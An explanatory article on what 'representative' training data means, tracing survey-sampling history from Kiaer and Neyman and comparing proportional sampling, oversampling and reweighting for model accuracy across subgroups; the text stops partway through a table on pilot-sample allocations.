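# What representative training data should mean for reliable behaviour across subgroups

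## What a representative sample is

A representative sample is a part of a population from which someone can draw conclusions about the whole. The idea comes from survey statistics, where researchers interview a few thousand people to learn about a whole country. People now also apply it to training data, the examples from which a machine-learning model learns to turn an input into a prediction. They often ask that this data be "representative" of the population the model will serve, hoping that the model will then work reliably for everyone, including members of small groups. Whether it does depends partly on what they mean by "representative", because the word has several meanings that call for different datasets.

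### Group A and group B

A population might contain two language groups, with 10% of people in group A and 90% in group B. A group's prevalence (γ) is its share of the population the model will serve, so γ is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. A group's allocation (α) is its share of the training set, which can differ from its prevalence. If a developer collects 500 examples from each group, A's allocation is 0.5, but its prevalence is still 0.1. Proportional sampling means collecting data so that allocation equals prevalence, so a training set of 1,000 would have 100 examples from A and 900 from B.

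Now suppose the finished model answers correctly for 95% of B and 60% of A. Loss is a measure of error, and its simplest version is the share of wrong answers, which is 5% for B and 40% for A. The average loss weights each group by its prevalence, so it is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 8.5%. This average is low even though the model is wrong for 40% of A, because A has a weight of only 0.1. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group, here 60%.

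A developer would set different priorities under the two measures. Raising accuracy on group B from 95% to 97% cuts the average loss by 1.8 points. Accuracy on group A would have to rise by 18 points to achieve the same cut. Someone who tracks only the average loss can usually reduce it more easily by working on B.

Rare situations raise a similar problem, although they are not groups of people. They are circumstances that seldom arise for any user, such as a vehicle stopped in the lane ahead.

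### What people mean by the word

In 1979 and 1980 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on how writers use the term "representative sampling". The last, *Representative Sampling, IV* (1980), covers the term's history from 1895 to 1939. Kruskal and Mosteller found six usages, which *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) sets out and applies to AI. Four of the six give some information about the data. Of the other two, one is praise, where a writer calls a dataset representative without giving a reason, and the other is a placeholder for a sampling method that the writer describes later.

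A sample can be representative because its members are typical. In the running example, that could mean a handful of people from the middle of group B. They resemble the average person well enough, but we would learn nothing about group A from them.

A representative sample can be a miniature of the population, with every group in the same proportion. If 10% of the population is in group A and 90% is in group B, a sample of 1,000 would have 100 people from A and 900 from B. A perfect miniature would also have to match the population on age, income and every other characteristic, and on every combination of them. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) points out that this is impossible, so somebody always has to choose which characteristics to match.

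A representative sample can mean one free of selective forces, where nothing in how the data was collected favoured some people over others. This depends on the process, not the result. A fair lottery for 1,000 places would usually give group A between 81 and 119 of them, but an unlucky draw that gave it 75 would still be representative in this sense.

A sample can also be representative in the sense of coverage, meaning that it includes every kind of person, in any proportion. For Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, the strict requirement is at least one observation from each relevant part of the population. A model seldom learns much from one example, so a more useful requirement for training is enough examples of each group or situation for the model to learn it. The 100/900 dataset, which is a miniature, also has coverage if 100 examples are enough to learn A. The 500/500 dataset may well have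 coverage, though it is not a miniature.

Dataset builders seem to have coverage in mind more often than proportion. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read papers that introduced datasets at two 2021 conferences, 108 from NeurIPS (machine learning) and 32 from ICCV (computer vision). Coverage appeared in 61% of the NeurIPS papers and 84% of the ICCV papers, while the idea of a sample as a miniature of the population appeared in 14% and 31%. Some papers could count towards both because a paper could use several notions. These figures reflect how authors described their data, which may differ from how they collected it. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also suspect that coverage came up more often because a popular documentation template included a question about geographic coverage.

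Chasalow and Levy note that "representation bias" can mean that a sample is out of proportion to the population, or that an imbalance leaves small groups with worse performance even when their share matches the population. The 100/900 dataset has no bias in the first sense but may have plenty in the second, and the obvious remedy of adding more of A creates bias in the first sense.

### Kiaer, Neyman and the dispute over selection

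Statisticians argued about much of this long before machine learning. In the late nineteenth century, official statisticians preferred to count everybody. According to *The rise of survey sampling* (Bethlehem, 2009), those who studied only part of a population often picked typical people and avoided extreme ones, following the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet's idea of the "average man".

Anders Kiaer, the first director of Norway's statistical bureau, wanted statistics to show the variation in a population as well as the average. From 1895 he argued that a well-chosen part of the population could be an "approximate miniature" of the whole. His main example was a survey for a proposed retirement and sickness insurance scheme, which collected about 80,000 forms by what he called the representative method. Kiaer used the 1891 census to set how many forms each area should supply. He took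 13 of Norway's 61 towns, including all five with more than 20,000 inhabitants, and 109 of 498 rural municipalities, balanced so that farming, forestry, industry, seafaring and fishing each had the right weight. Enumerators had instructions to visit well-to-do and poor-looking houses as well as middle-class ones.

Even this miniature used unequal sampling rates. The survey took one person in sixteen in Kristiania (now Oslo) and up to one in three in the smallest towns because, as Bethlehem explains, each small town in the sample also represented similar towns that were not sampled.

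The International Statistical Institute (ISI) received Kiaer's method badly at its 1895 meeting in Bern. The Bavarian statistician Georg von Mayr replied that one should not calculate where one can observe, and a Swiss delegate objected to giving partial surveys the same standing as serious statistics. The critics had a point, since Kiaer could not calculate how far his estimates might be from the truth.

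When a large sample is selected at random, probability theory gives the likely size of its error. Brewer, in *The First Controversy*, credits Lucien March with suggesting random selection to the ISI in 1903, and the British statistician Arthur Bowley then developed the theory. The rival approach, purposive selection, was closer to Kiaer's method. The investigator picks whole districts whose known averages match the country's and trusts that the unknown averages will match too. In 1925 the ISI accepted sampling and left investigators free to use either approach.

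The statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani used purposive selection to choose which part of Italy's 1921 census to keep, because the original forms were due to be destroyed. They kept 29 of the country's 214 districts, picked so that the averages of seven characteristics agreed with the national ones. *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) reports that those seven averages agreed well, but averages of other characteristics often did not, and the spread of values matched worse still, including for the seven. Neyman traced the weakness to an assumption that the known characteristics are linearly related to the unknown ones. When he plotted income against birth rate across the Italian districts, the relationship was far from linear.

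Neyman then applied the word "representative" to the sampling method rather than the sample. He called a method representative if it lets the statistician calculate a confidence interval from every possible sample and if, whatever the population is like, these intervals miss the true value no more often than a limit fixed in advance. Random sampling within strata, the groups into which the statistician first divides the population, meets this definition, but purposive selection does not, because its accuracy depends on assumptions that nobody can check without a much larger enquiry.

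This definition doesn't require sampling each group in proportion to its size. Bowley had sampled strata that way, but Neyman saw no need for this and worked out which unequal division gives the most precise estimate. He still recommended proportional sampling when nobody knows in advance what questions people will use the data to answer, as in the Italian case. By 1952 Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson had generalised the result to any selection probabilities, Bethlehem writes, provided that they are known and greater than zero.

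Suppose the population in the running case is 100,000, and 40% of A and 20% of B own a bicycle, which makes 22% overall. A surveyor interviews 500 people from each group and finds 200 owners in A and 100 in B. The raw figure is 300 in 1,000, or 30%, which is far too high. But each interviewee from A had a 1 in 20 chance of selection and so represents 20 people, while each from B represents 180. Weighting the counts accordingly, 200 × 20 + 100 × 180 gives 22,000 owners, or 22%. The method is therefore representative even though the sample it produced is lopsided.

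The two designs do differ in precision. The 95% margin of error on the overall figure would be about 2.5 percentage points with a proportional 100/900 sample and 3.2 with the 500/500 sample. For group A alone, it would be nearly 10 points with the proportional sample and about 4 with the 500/500 sample. Which design is better therefore depends on whether the surveyor cares more about the country or about group A.

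Much training data doesn't meet Neyman's definition. It often comes from records kept for another purpose or from scraping the internet, so nobody knows how likely any one person was to be included. A developer can still weight such data, but without the guarantee that survey statisticians get from their weights.

### Training a model is a different job

A developer who has 100 examples of A and 900 of B can change the balance in three ways. Oversampling means collecting more examples of A than its prevalence would give, say another 400, and is the only one of the three that adds new information about A. Resampling changes the proportions within the existing data, either by including each example of A nine times or by dropping 800 examples of B. Reweighting keeps the data unchanged but gives some examples more weight in the training loss, so that a mistake on A might count nine times as much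 as one on B.

The balance between A and B matters less for a survey than for a predictor. The surveyor wants one number about the whole population, and A is a tenth of that population, so an error of five points in the figure for A moves the total by half a point. Errors in the two groups can also cancel out. A predictor has to give an answer for each person, and the model's accuracy on B doesn't help a member of A who gets a wrong answer.

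The tasks also differ, because the surveyor measures a quantity and the model has to find a rule that connects inputs to outputs. If the same rule holds in both groups, the model can learn most of what it needs for A from the 900 examples of B, and A's share of the data hardly matters. If the rules differ, the model has to learn A's from 100 examples. A model too simple to hold both rules will compromise, and training on average loss makes the compromise favour B. So the right composition depends on how alike the groups' rules are and on what the model can represent, neither of which mattered in the bicycle survey.

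Testing a finished model is much closer to survey work, because the aim is to estimate its accuracy in a population. That may be why an industrial working group on aircraft, trains and cars considered requiring only the test data to be representative. The group's white paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), defines representative data as having key characteristics in similar proportions to the population. It calls the proposal "very controversial" among the members. They objected that developers would discover a weak training set late and at greater cost, and that the process would lose one layer of checking.

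Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found some direct evidence that the choice between a miniature and a coverage sample changes the resulting model. They trained models to predict the logarithm of income from US census data on California, using samples of about 31,000 people. A miniature did almost as well as the full training set, which was five times larger. A coverage sample that favoured unusual people had about 5% more squared error on the general population, but it narrowed the gap between the predictions for White and for Native American residents from 0.24 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another way of drawing a diverse sample raised the error by only about 1% and narrowed the gap less, to 0.21. These gaps measure how similar the predictions for the two groups are, not how accurate they are for Native Americans, who made up 0.9% of the data. The experiment therefore doesn't settle how coverage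 affects worst-group accuracy.

There are four main views about what developers should aim for instead of just "representative" data. The most familiar is that training data should match the population the model will serve. The second is that developers should oversample rare groups. The third is that they should leave the data alone and change the training objective, for instance with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a model to minimise the loss on the group it serves worst. The fourth is that a group's share of the data is often not what matters.

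## The view that training data should match the population

On this view, developers should sample each group in proportion to its share of the population. The usual method is random selection, which brings each group close to that share without quotas.

### Estimating the average loss

Written as a formula, the average loss in use is:

L = γ × L_A + (1 − γ) × L_B

In a random sample where A's allocation is α, the expected loss is α × L_A + (1 − α) × L_B. This equals the loss in use when α = γ, so a proportional random sample gives an unbiased estimate, meaning that its errors average to zero across samples. When α differs from γ, the estimate is off by (α − γ) × (L_A − L_B) on average. The model in the running example is wrong for 40% of A and 5% of B, so its average loss in use is 8.5%. A 500/500 sample would give an average estimate of 22.5%, which is 14 points too high.

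This matters because training compares many candidate rules and keeps the one with the lowest loss on the data. Suppose a second rule is wrong for 20% of A and 10% of B. It makes 110 mistakes per 1,000 people, against 85 for the first rule. But on the 500/500 data its loss is 15%, against 22.5% for the first rule, so training would choose it. A developer who wants the fewest mistakes in total should therefore prefer proportional data, although members of A might well prefer the second rule.

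The estimate is unbiased only if someone chose the rule without looking at the sample, which is why developers keep separate test data. A developer could also weight the 500/500 sample back to 10% and 90%, as in the bicycle survey. So proportional sampling works, but other designs can estimate the average too.

### Characteristics nobody recorded

Weighting only works for groups that the developer has thought of and recorded, while random selection works without identifying groups in advance. If 2% of the population uses a screen reader, a random sample of 10,000 people will usually include between 173 and 227 of them, even if nobody asked about screen readers. The same holds for every other characteristic and every combination of characteristics. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician Margaret Hogg's argument that only a random sample lets someone reason from the characteristics they have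 tested "to representativeness where no test is possible".

The number of groups also grows quickly when characteristics are combined. Ten yes/no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, so a sample of 10,000 people would average fewer than ten per combination. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention a 2020 attempt to balance the demographics of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. It could balance only one attribute at a time, because combinations such as race and gender left too few images.

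Random selection protects the developer only on average, so a particular sample can still be unrepresentative. The statistician Frederick Stephan remarked in 1939 that protection on average is little comfort to "the victim of a poor draw".

### Base rates and predicted risks

Proportional sampling also preserves base rates, which are the frequencies of the outcomes a model predicts. Base rates matter most when the model gives a probability. A model is calibrated if about 10% of the patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk have the disease.

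If a disease affects 1% of patients, a dataset of 10,000 has 100 sick patients and 9,900 healthy ones. Suppose the developer adds sick patients until there are 9,900 of each. The training data then has 99 times as many sick patients of every kind and the same number of healthy ones, so the model learns odds of disease (the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease) that are 99 times too high. It predicts a 50% risk for a patient whose true risk is 1%. For a patient whose true risk is 5%, the odds rise from 1:19 to 99:19, which is a predicted risk of 84%.

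The correction is to divide the predicted odds by 99. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derive it for the case where the developer drops healthy patients instead:

p = βp_s / (βp_s − p_s + 1)

Here p_s is the risk predicted from the balanced data, β is the share of healthy patients kept (1/99 in this example) and p is the corrected risk. When p_s is 84%, p is 5%. Logistic regression, a standard model that adds up each characteristic's effect on the logarithm of the odds, needs only a change to its constant term. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the amount to subtract from that term, which here is ln 99, or about 4.6.

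The correction works only if the developer knows the true base rate and the added cases resemble those that would have turned up anyway. King and Zeng give the example of a researcher who compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random selection of people without the disease. The patients also differ from the comparison group in having sought care and had the right tests, and dividing the odds by a constant doesn't correct for that difference.

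In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) trained logistic regression models to predict whether ovarian tumours were malignant, using data from 3,369 women, about 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. They balanced the training data in three ways: dropping benign cases, repeating malignant ones, and using SMOTE, which creates artificial cases in between real ones. None of these made the models better at ranking malignant tumours above benign ones, and all of them made the predicted risks much too high.

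They also ran simulations. With a 1% base rate, balancing raised the log odds by 4.5 or more in the median run, about what the arithmetic above implies. Recalibration, which refits the constant term on the original data, removed almost all of this error.

Developers often balance data because a model trained on the original data misses too many rare cases. In the tumour study, the uncorrected model detected only 31% of malignant tumours when it flagged patients with a predicted risk above 50%. Balancing the data raised this to roughly 70% to 75%. Lowering the threshold to 19%, the base rate in the training data, had much the same effect without changing the predicted risks.

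Later tests mostly agree, with some exceptions:

- Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the simulations to more flexible models. Balancing never improved average calibration, though it slightly improved ranking for two model types, support vector machines and random forests. Recalibration didn't always repair the damage, perhaps because theirs adjusted only the constant term.
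- Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, used ten real clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. Balancing brought no general gain in ranking and made the predicted probabilities less accurate. In one intensive-care dataset, dropping common cases did improve ranking, but the squared error of the predictions rose from 0.016 to 0.118.
- Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found a smaller problem. The average gap between predicted and observed risk went from 0.052 to 0.061 with SMOTE, but to 0.186 when Liu dropped common cases. Recalibrating the SMOTE models on separate data cut their gap to about 0.02, lower than without any balancing. The simple odds correction doesn't work for SMOTE, because the artificial cases change what a sick patient looks like to the model.

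This evidence is about balancing outcomes, so it applies less directly to balancing groups. Suppose the disease affects 3% of group A and 1% of group B, so the overall rate is 1.2%. Giving each group half of the data raises the rate to 2%, which distorts it far less than going from 1% to 50%. If the model can tell the groups apart, it can still learn the right rate for each. These studies also reused or interpolated existing cases, so they don't show what newly collected ones would add.

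### Large samples with biased selection

These advantages depend on how people got into the data, and even a large dataset can be badly wrong. The American magazine *Literary Digest* correctly predicted the winner of four presidential elections from 1920 to 1932 by posting out ballots and counting the replies. In 1936 it sent ballots to 10 million people and got 2.4 million back. The replies pointed to a win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* gives two reasons. The names came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations, which favoured wealthier people during the Great Depression, and Landon's supporters were more likely to reply.

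More recently, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, measured the error in three surveys by comparing them with official counts of how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Average responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
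| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

Bradley and colleagues break the error of a sample average into three parts:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the number of respondents and σ is the spread of the answers, which is about 0.5 for a yes/no question that splits people fairly evenly. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the data. With 250,000 respondents from about 255 million adults, the square root is about 32. A correlation of 0.01 then produces an error of 16 points. Random selection typically keeps ρ near 1/√N, or 0.00006.

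The effective sample size is the number of randomly selected people who would give an equally accurate estimate. A random sample of m people has an expected squared error of σ²/m, and setting this equal to 0.17² gives an m of about 9. Bradley and colleagues estimated that Delphi-Facebook's effective sample size in April 2021 was under 10. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would have left the error about the same but made the reported margin of error even smaller.

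Weighting didn't correct the large surveys' errors. Delphi-Facebook weighted its responses by age and gender but not by education, so people with no more than a high school education made up 21% of the weighted sample but 39% of adults. Household Pulse did weight by education and race, and its estimate was still off by 14 points. This supports the argument about unrecorded characteristics, since matching the population on a sensible set of recorded ones wasn't enough. Axios-Ipsos recruited its panel by randomly sampling postal addresses and gave tablets to people without internet access.

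*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar result from India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was wrong by 37 percentage points on average and one with 2,700 was wrong by 14. The study's 2023 preprint gives the two surveys effective sample sizes of 2 and 9. Smaller surveys can also be inaccurate, as in *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, where 29 of 34 German surveys differed significantly from the official vaccination rate.

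The formula holds for any quantity, including a model's loss on each person. If the model has lower loss on people who appear in scraped data than on people who don't, the average loss in that data will be lower than the population average, however much data there is.

### Which population

Survey statisticians distinguish the target population, which they want to learn about, from the frame population, which they can draw a sample from. In the Delphi-Facebook survey, the target was American adults and the frame was active Facebook users. A developer also has to choose a target population, which could consist of residents, the system's users, or individual uses of the system.

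Suppose a country has a million residents, of whom 100,000 are in group A and 900,000 in group B. A speech recognition tool has 20,000 users from A and 450,000 from B. Each user from A makes ten requests a day, and each user from B makes two.

| Population | Group A's prevalence | Examples of A in a proportional 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10% | 1,000 |
| Users | 4.3% | 430 |
| Uses | 18.2% | 1,820 |

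Training data can match the population of requests, users or residents. Matching requests minimises mistakes per request, and matching users minimises mistakes per person served. Matching residents makes more sense for a public service that everyone is entitled to use. Article 10 of the EU AI Act ties representativeness to a system's intended purpose, but the developer still has to define that purpose.

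Current users are a risky choice if the tool already works badly for A. Some members of A will stop using it, so A's share of users will fall, and the next proportional dataset will contain even fewer of them. The model could then get worse for A even though the developer followed the rule exactly.

### A 1% group in 10,000 examples

Even if a sample is drawn perfectly at random from the right population, a group that makes up 1% of that population supplies only about 100 of 10,000 examples. That may be too few unless the group follows much the same rule as everyone else. Kiaer's idea that a sample should be an accurate miniature of the population doesn't solve this problem.

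The failure is also hard to detect from average accuracy. Suppose the model is right for 95% of everyone else but only 50% of the small group. Its overall accuracy is 94.55%, compared with 95% if it served the group equally well. With 10,000 test examples, the margin of error is about 0.43 points, so the 0.45-point difference is barely larger than the noise. The estimate of overall accuracy is still unbiased, but overall accuracy hardly depends on the small group.

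Supporters of proportional sampling can reply that the developer should collect more data overall. With 100,000 examples, the small group would have 1,000, and every other small group would also have ten times as many examples, including groups nobody has identified. This is a reasonable answer when data is cheap to collect and the selection is random.

If a group makes up 1% of the population, a developer who keeps the data matched to the population has to collect 90,000 more examples to gain 900 from the group. The other 89,100 come from people the model may already serve well. At $2 per example, this costs $180,000, compared with $1,800 for 900 examples from the group alone. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, reaching 1,000 examples takes a million in total.

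How much a developer saves by sampling a group directly depends on being able to find its members. If nobody knows who they are, the developer may have to screen about 90,000 people to find 900, although only those 900 need full data. King and Zeng had an easier case in the study of war because lists of wars already existed. Of their 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, only 1,042 were of pairs at war. They calculated that researchers adding new variables could save up to 99% of their non-fixed collection costs by taking all the wars and a small random share of the peaceful pairs, then correcting for the altered base rate.

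## The view that rare groups should be deliberately oversampled

On this view, developers should give a small group a larger share of the training data than it has of the population. This requires far fewer examples than enlarging a proportional dataset until it includes enough of the group. How much to oversample depends on the developer's goal. Survey statisticians found an answer to a similar problem a century ago, but developers need to adapt it for training data.

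### Neyman's allocation

Surveyors who oversample usually start by dividing the population into strata and drawing a random sample from each. Wright (2014), in *A Simple Method of Exact Optimal Sample Allocation under Stratification*, gives several reasons for stratifying. The surveyor may want an estimate of known precision for each stratum, or may need different collection methods in cities and on farmland. Stratifying can also make the overall estimate more precise if people within each stratum resemble one another.

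Suppose the surveyor can afford n interviews and wants the most precise estimate of the overall mean. Neyman's 1934 paper gives the number to hold in each stratum:

n_h = n × N_h S_h / (N_1 S_1 + N_2 S_2 + …)

Each stratum's sample size is proportional to N_h, the number of people in stratum h, times S_h, the standard deviation of their answers, which measures how far answers typically fall from the stratum's average. A large stratum gets more interviews because it has more influence on the total, and a varied one gets more because its average is harder to estimate. If everybody in a stratum gave the same answer, one interview would be enough. Wright notes that Tschuprow had published the same result in 1923.

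In the bicycle survey, 40% of group A and 20% of group B own a bicycle, which gives standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.40. Group A is 10% of the population, so its share of the interviews should be 0.1 × 0.49 / (0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.40), or 12%. Group A then gets 120 of 1,000 interviews instead of 100, and the margin of error on the overall figure stays at about 2.5 points.

The formula would give A half of the interviews only if answers in A had nine times the standard deviation of answers in B. Differences that large are possible in surveys of businesses, but not in this one, because the standard deviation of a yes/no answer can't be much more than 0.5. Neyman's allocation is therefore a weak reason to oversample a minority. Surveyors mostly oversample minorities because they want to know about the minority itself.

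### A health survey that oversamples minorities

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) measures the health of people in the United States through interviews and physical examinations. *National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, 2015−2018* (Chen, Clark and colleagues, 2020) describes a design that oversampled Hispanic, Black and Asian people. Among the rest of the population, it also oversampled people on low incomes, children under 12 and people aged 80 or over.

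The designers divided the population into 87 groups by race and Hispanic origin, income, sex and age, and set a sampling rate for each. As in the bicycle survey, each participant's starting weight is the number of people they represent. The starting weight was 1,815 for an Asian man in his fifties and 20,224 for a man of the same age who was in the "white or other" category and had an income above the low-income threshold. The Asian man was about eleven times as likely to be in the sample, and each of his answers counted for about an eleventh as much in national estimates. Statisticians then adjusted the weights for people who didn't take part and scaled them to match known population totals.

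Chen and colleagues say that even with this design, analysts need to combine at least four years of data to get reliable estimates for most of the 87 groups. Oversampling one group also takes interviews away from others. The National Center for Health Statistics explains in its overview *National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES)*, updated in September 2026, that the total sample is fixed for practical reasons, so when it starts to oversample a new group, it has to interview fewer people from the rest.

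Someone also has to choose which groups to oversample. From 1999 to 2006 the survey oversampled people of Mexican origin but not other Hispanic people, so its sample wasn't designed to give national estimates for Hispanic people as a whole. The choice also changes over time. According to the National Center for Health Statistics' *Supporting Statement B* (2025), the survey oversampled no racial or ethnic group between August 2021 and August 2023. The 2025–2026 design oversamples Black people, children and people aged 65 or over, but the sample may still include too few Asian participants for some estimates by sex or age.

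### What the overall estimate loses

Oversampling usually makes the overall estimate less precise, and the design effect measures the loss. In *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, Kalton, Brick and Lê define the design effect as the variance of an estimate under the chosen design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. For an unbiased estimate, variance is the expected squared error.

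In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish derived a simple version that covers only the effect of unequal weights. The documentation for *deffK*, a function that calculates it in the programming language R, gives the formula:

design effect = 1 + (variance of the weights) / (mean weight)²

If group A is 10% of the population and group B is the rest, a surveyor who interviews 500 people from each must weight each answer from A by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and each answer from B by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The mean weight is 1 and every weight is 0.8 away from it, so the variance is 0.64 and the design effect is 1.64. The 1,000 interviews therefore estimate the overall mean about as precisely as a simple random sample of 610. In return, the surveyor has 500 interviews with A instead of the 100 expected from a proportional sample.

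Kish's formula assumes that answers vary by the same amount in every group. If they don't, unequal weights can be efficient. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* gives business surveys as an example.

### The allocation that minimises average loss

For a survey of the overall mean, then, oversampling A is a sacrifice. For training a model it may not be. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, worked out how a developer should divide a training set of fixed size to get the lowest average loss. They assumed that the loss on group g roughly follows a scaling law, a formula for how error falls as data grows:

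loss_g ≈ σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g

- n_g is the number of training examples from group g, and n is the number from all groups together.
- σ_g² sets the size of the part of the loss that only the group's own examples can reduce. (σ_g is a constant for the group, not the spread of its answers.)
- τ_g² sets the size of the part that examples from any group can reduce.
- δ_g is the loss that would remain however much data the developer collected.
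- p and q set how fast those two parts shrink. If p is 1, doubling a group's examples halves the first part. If p is 0.5, halving it takes four times as many.

Suppose income rises with experience at the same rate in both groups but starts at a different level in each. Examples from either group help the model learn the rate, but only examples from A help it learn A's starting level. Rolf and colleagues show that in a linear model like this, the group's own part of the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n_g, so p is 1. If group membership makes no difference to the prediction, and the model reflects this, σ_g is zero and any division of the data works equally well.

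The average loss is the sum of these group losses, each multiplied by the group's prevalence, γ_g. The developer has fixed n, so only the first part depends on how the data is divided. At the best division, one more example must lower the average loss by the same amount whichever group it comes from, because otherwise the developer could do better by swapping an example from one group for one from another. This condition gives the best allocation, α_g:

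α_g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / Σ_k (γ_k σ_k²)^(1/(p+1))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the groups, so that the shares add up to 1.

Suppose σ² is the same for A and B. With p = 1, the exponent is ½, so the shares are in the ratio √0.1 to √0.9, or 1 to 3, and A should get 25% of the data. With p = 0.5, A should get about 19%. As p approaches zero, the exponent approaches 1 and A's share approaches its prevalence of 10%.

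So a developer who cares only about the average loss should still oversample A in this case, because each additional example from a group helps less than the one before. In a proportional dataset of 1,000, with 100 examples from A and 900 from B, and with p = 1, one more example from A reduces A's loss by about 81 times as much as one more from B reduces B's. Since B has nine times as many people, the example from A reduces the average loss by about nine times as much.

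This result depends on the constants. If σ² were four times as large for A as for B, A's share would rise to 40%. If it were less than a ninth as large, A would be so easy to learn that its share would fall below 10%. A developer can't tell from prevalence alone which case applies.

### Why this differs from Neyman's answer

Group A is a tenth of the population, so an error of 10 points in a survey's figure for A moves the overall mean by only 1 point, a squared error of 1. A predictor that is off by 10 points for each member of A has a squared error of 100 on that tenth, which adds 10 to the average loss. The survey's variance therefore weights each group by the square of its share, while average loss weights it by the share itself, so a small group such as A matters much less to the surveyor.

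With equal standard deviations, a survey to estimate a fixed model's average loss has the lowest variance when sample sizes are proportional to γ. When training a model with p = 1, sample sizes proportional to √γ minimise average loss. Rolf and colleagues derive both rules.

A developer might instead care most about worst-group accuracy. If the two groups have the same constants, training on equal numbers of examples from each maximises it.

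The table compares the three aims for 1,000 examples, with p = 1 and σ² set so that a group with 100 examples has 10 percentage points of error that more of its own data could remove. The last column treats the same 1,000 people as a survey sample with equally spread answers.

| Aim | A's share | Removable error, A | Removable error, B | Average | Worth for the overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
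| Precise overall mean | 10% | 10 points | 1.1 points | 2.0 points | 1,000 interviews |
| Lowest average loss | 25% | 4 points | 1.3 points | 1.6 points | 893 interviews |
| Best worst group | 50% | 2 points | 2 points | 2.0 points | 610 interviews |

Training on the proportional or the equal dataset gives the same average error here, but A's error is five times as high with the proportional one. A developer who already has the proportional dataset can also avoid the loss to B by keeping all 900 examples of B and collecting 200 more of A. A then makes up 25% of the 1,200 examples, and under this scaling law neither group is worse off.

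### How strong the case is with real data

The proportional and equal datasets tie only when p is 1. With smaller values of p, the average gains less from oversampling. The next table shows how the removable part of the loss changes compared with a proportional dataset of the same size, again with equal constants.

| p | Best share of A for the average | Average at that share | Average with A at 50% | A's own loss with A at 50% |
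|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20% lower | unchanged | 80% lower |
| 0.5 | 19% | 3% lower | 12% higher | 55% lower |
| 0.2 | 14% | 0.2% lower | 7% higher | 28% lower |

Rolf and colleagues fitted the scaling law to five datasets, letting p differ between groups. The fitted p was about 0.5 for a dataset of small images of animals and vehicles, and ranged from about 0.02 to 0.21 for the other four, which covered skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and incomes. They warn against reading much into the exact values, since quite different parameters can fit the same data. But if p really is that low, a developer who wants a lower average loss has little reason to oversample unless σ² is much larger for the small group, so the better reason to oversample is that it helps that group.

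Rolf and colleagues also trained models on different mixes of two groups while keeping the size of the training set fixed. Average loss changed little across a wide middle range of mixes, even where the losses of the individual groups changed considerably. It rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training data in the image task, and when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20% in the skin-lesion task. A developer may therefore have considerable room to favour the worse-served group before average performance suffers. They also found that the mix of data influenced performance more consistently than weighting did.

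Adding examples from one group can raise another group's loss, which the scaling law assumes never happens. In the skin-lesion data, one study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed benign lesions. When Rolf and colleagues left that study out of training, the model became better at ranking malignant lesions above benign ones in the other studies. Its score rose from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

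### Choosing the allocation from a pilot sample

A developer doesn't know σ² or p in advance. Rolf and colleagues tested whether a small pilot sample could be used to estimate them, using reviews from the book website Goodreads. The model predicted a reviewer's 1-to-5 rating from the text of the review. The two groups were reviews of history and biography books (38% of the population) and reviews of fantasy and paranormal books (62%).

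They drew a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each group and fitted the scaling law to it. They then calculated which mix should give the lowest loss on the worse-served genre, drew a new training set with that mix and trained a model on it. The new sets had 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 reviews. For comparison, they trained models on sets of the same sizes with the population's proportions and with equal numbers from each genre. They ran the procedure ten times, each time with a new pilot sample.

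On average, the mix chosen from the pilot gave the lowest worst-group loss at all four sizes without raising the average loss. This is encouraging because neither simple rule did as well.

The recommended mixes varied a lot from one pilot to the next, however:

| New training set | Recommended share of one genre, across ten pilots |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.02% to 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% to 5% |
| 20,000 | 0.005% to 14% |
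| 40,000 | 0.002% to 82% |

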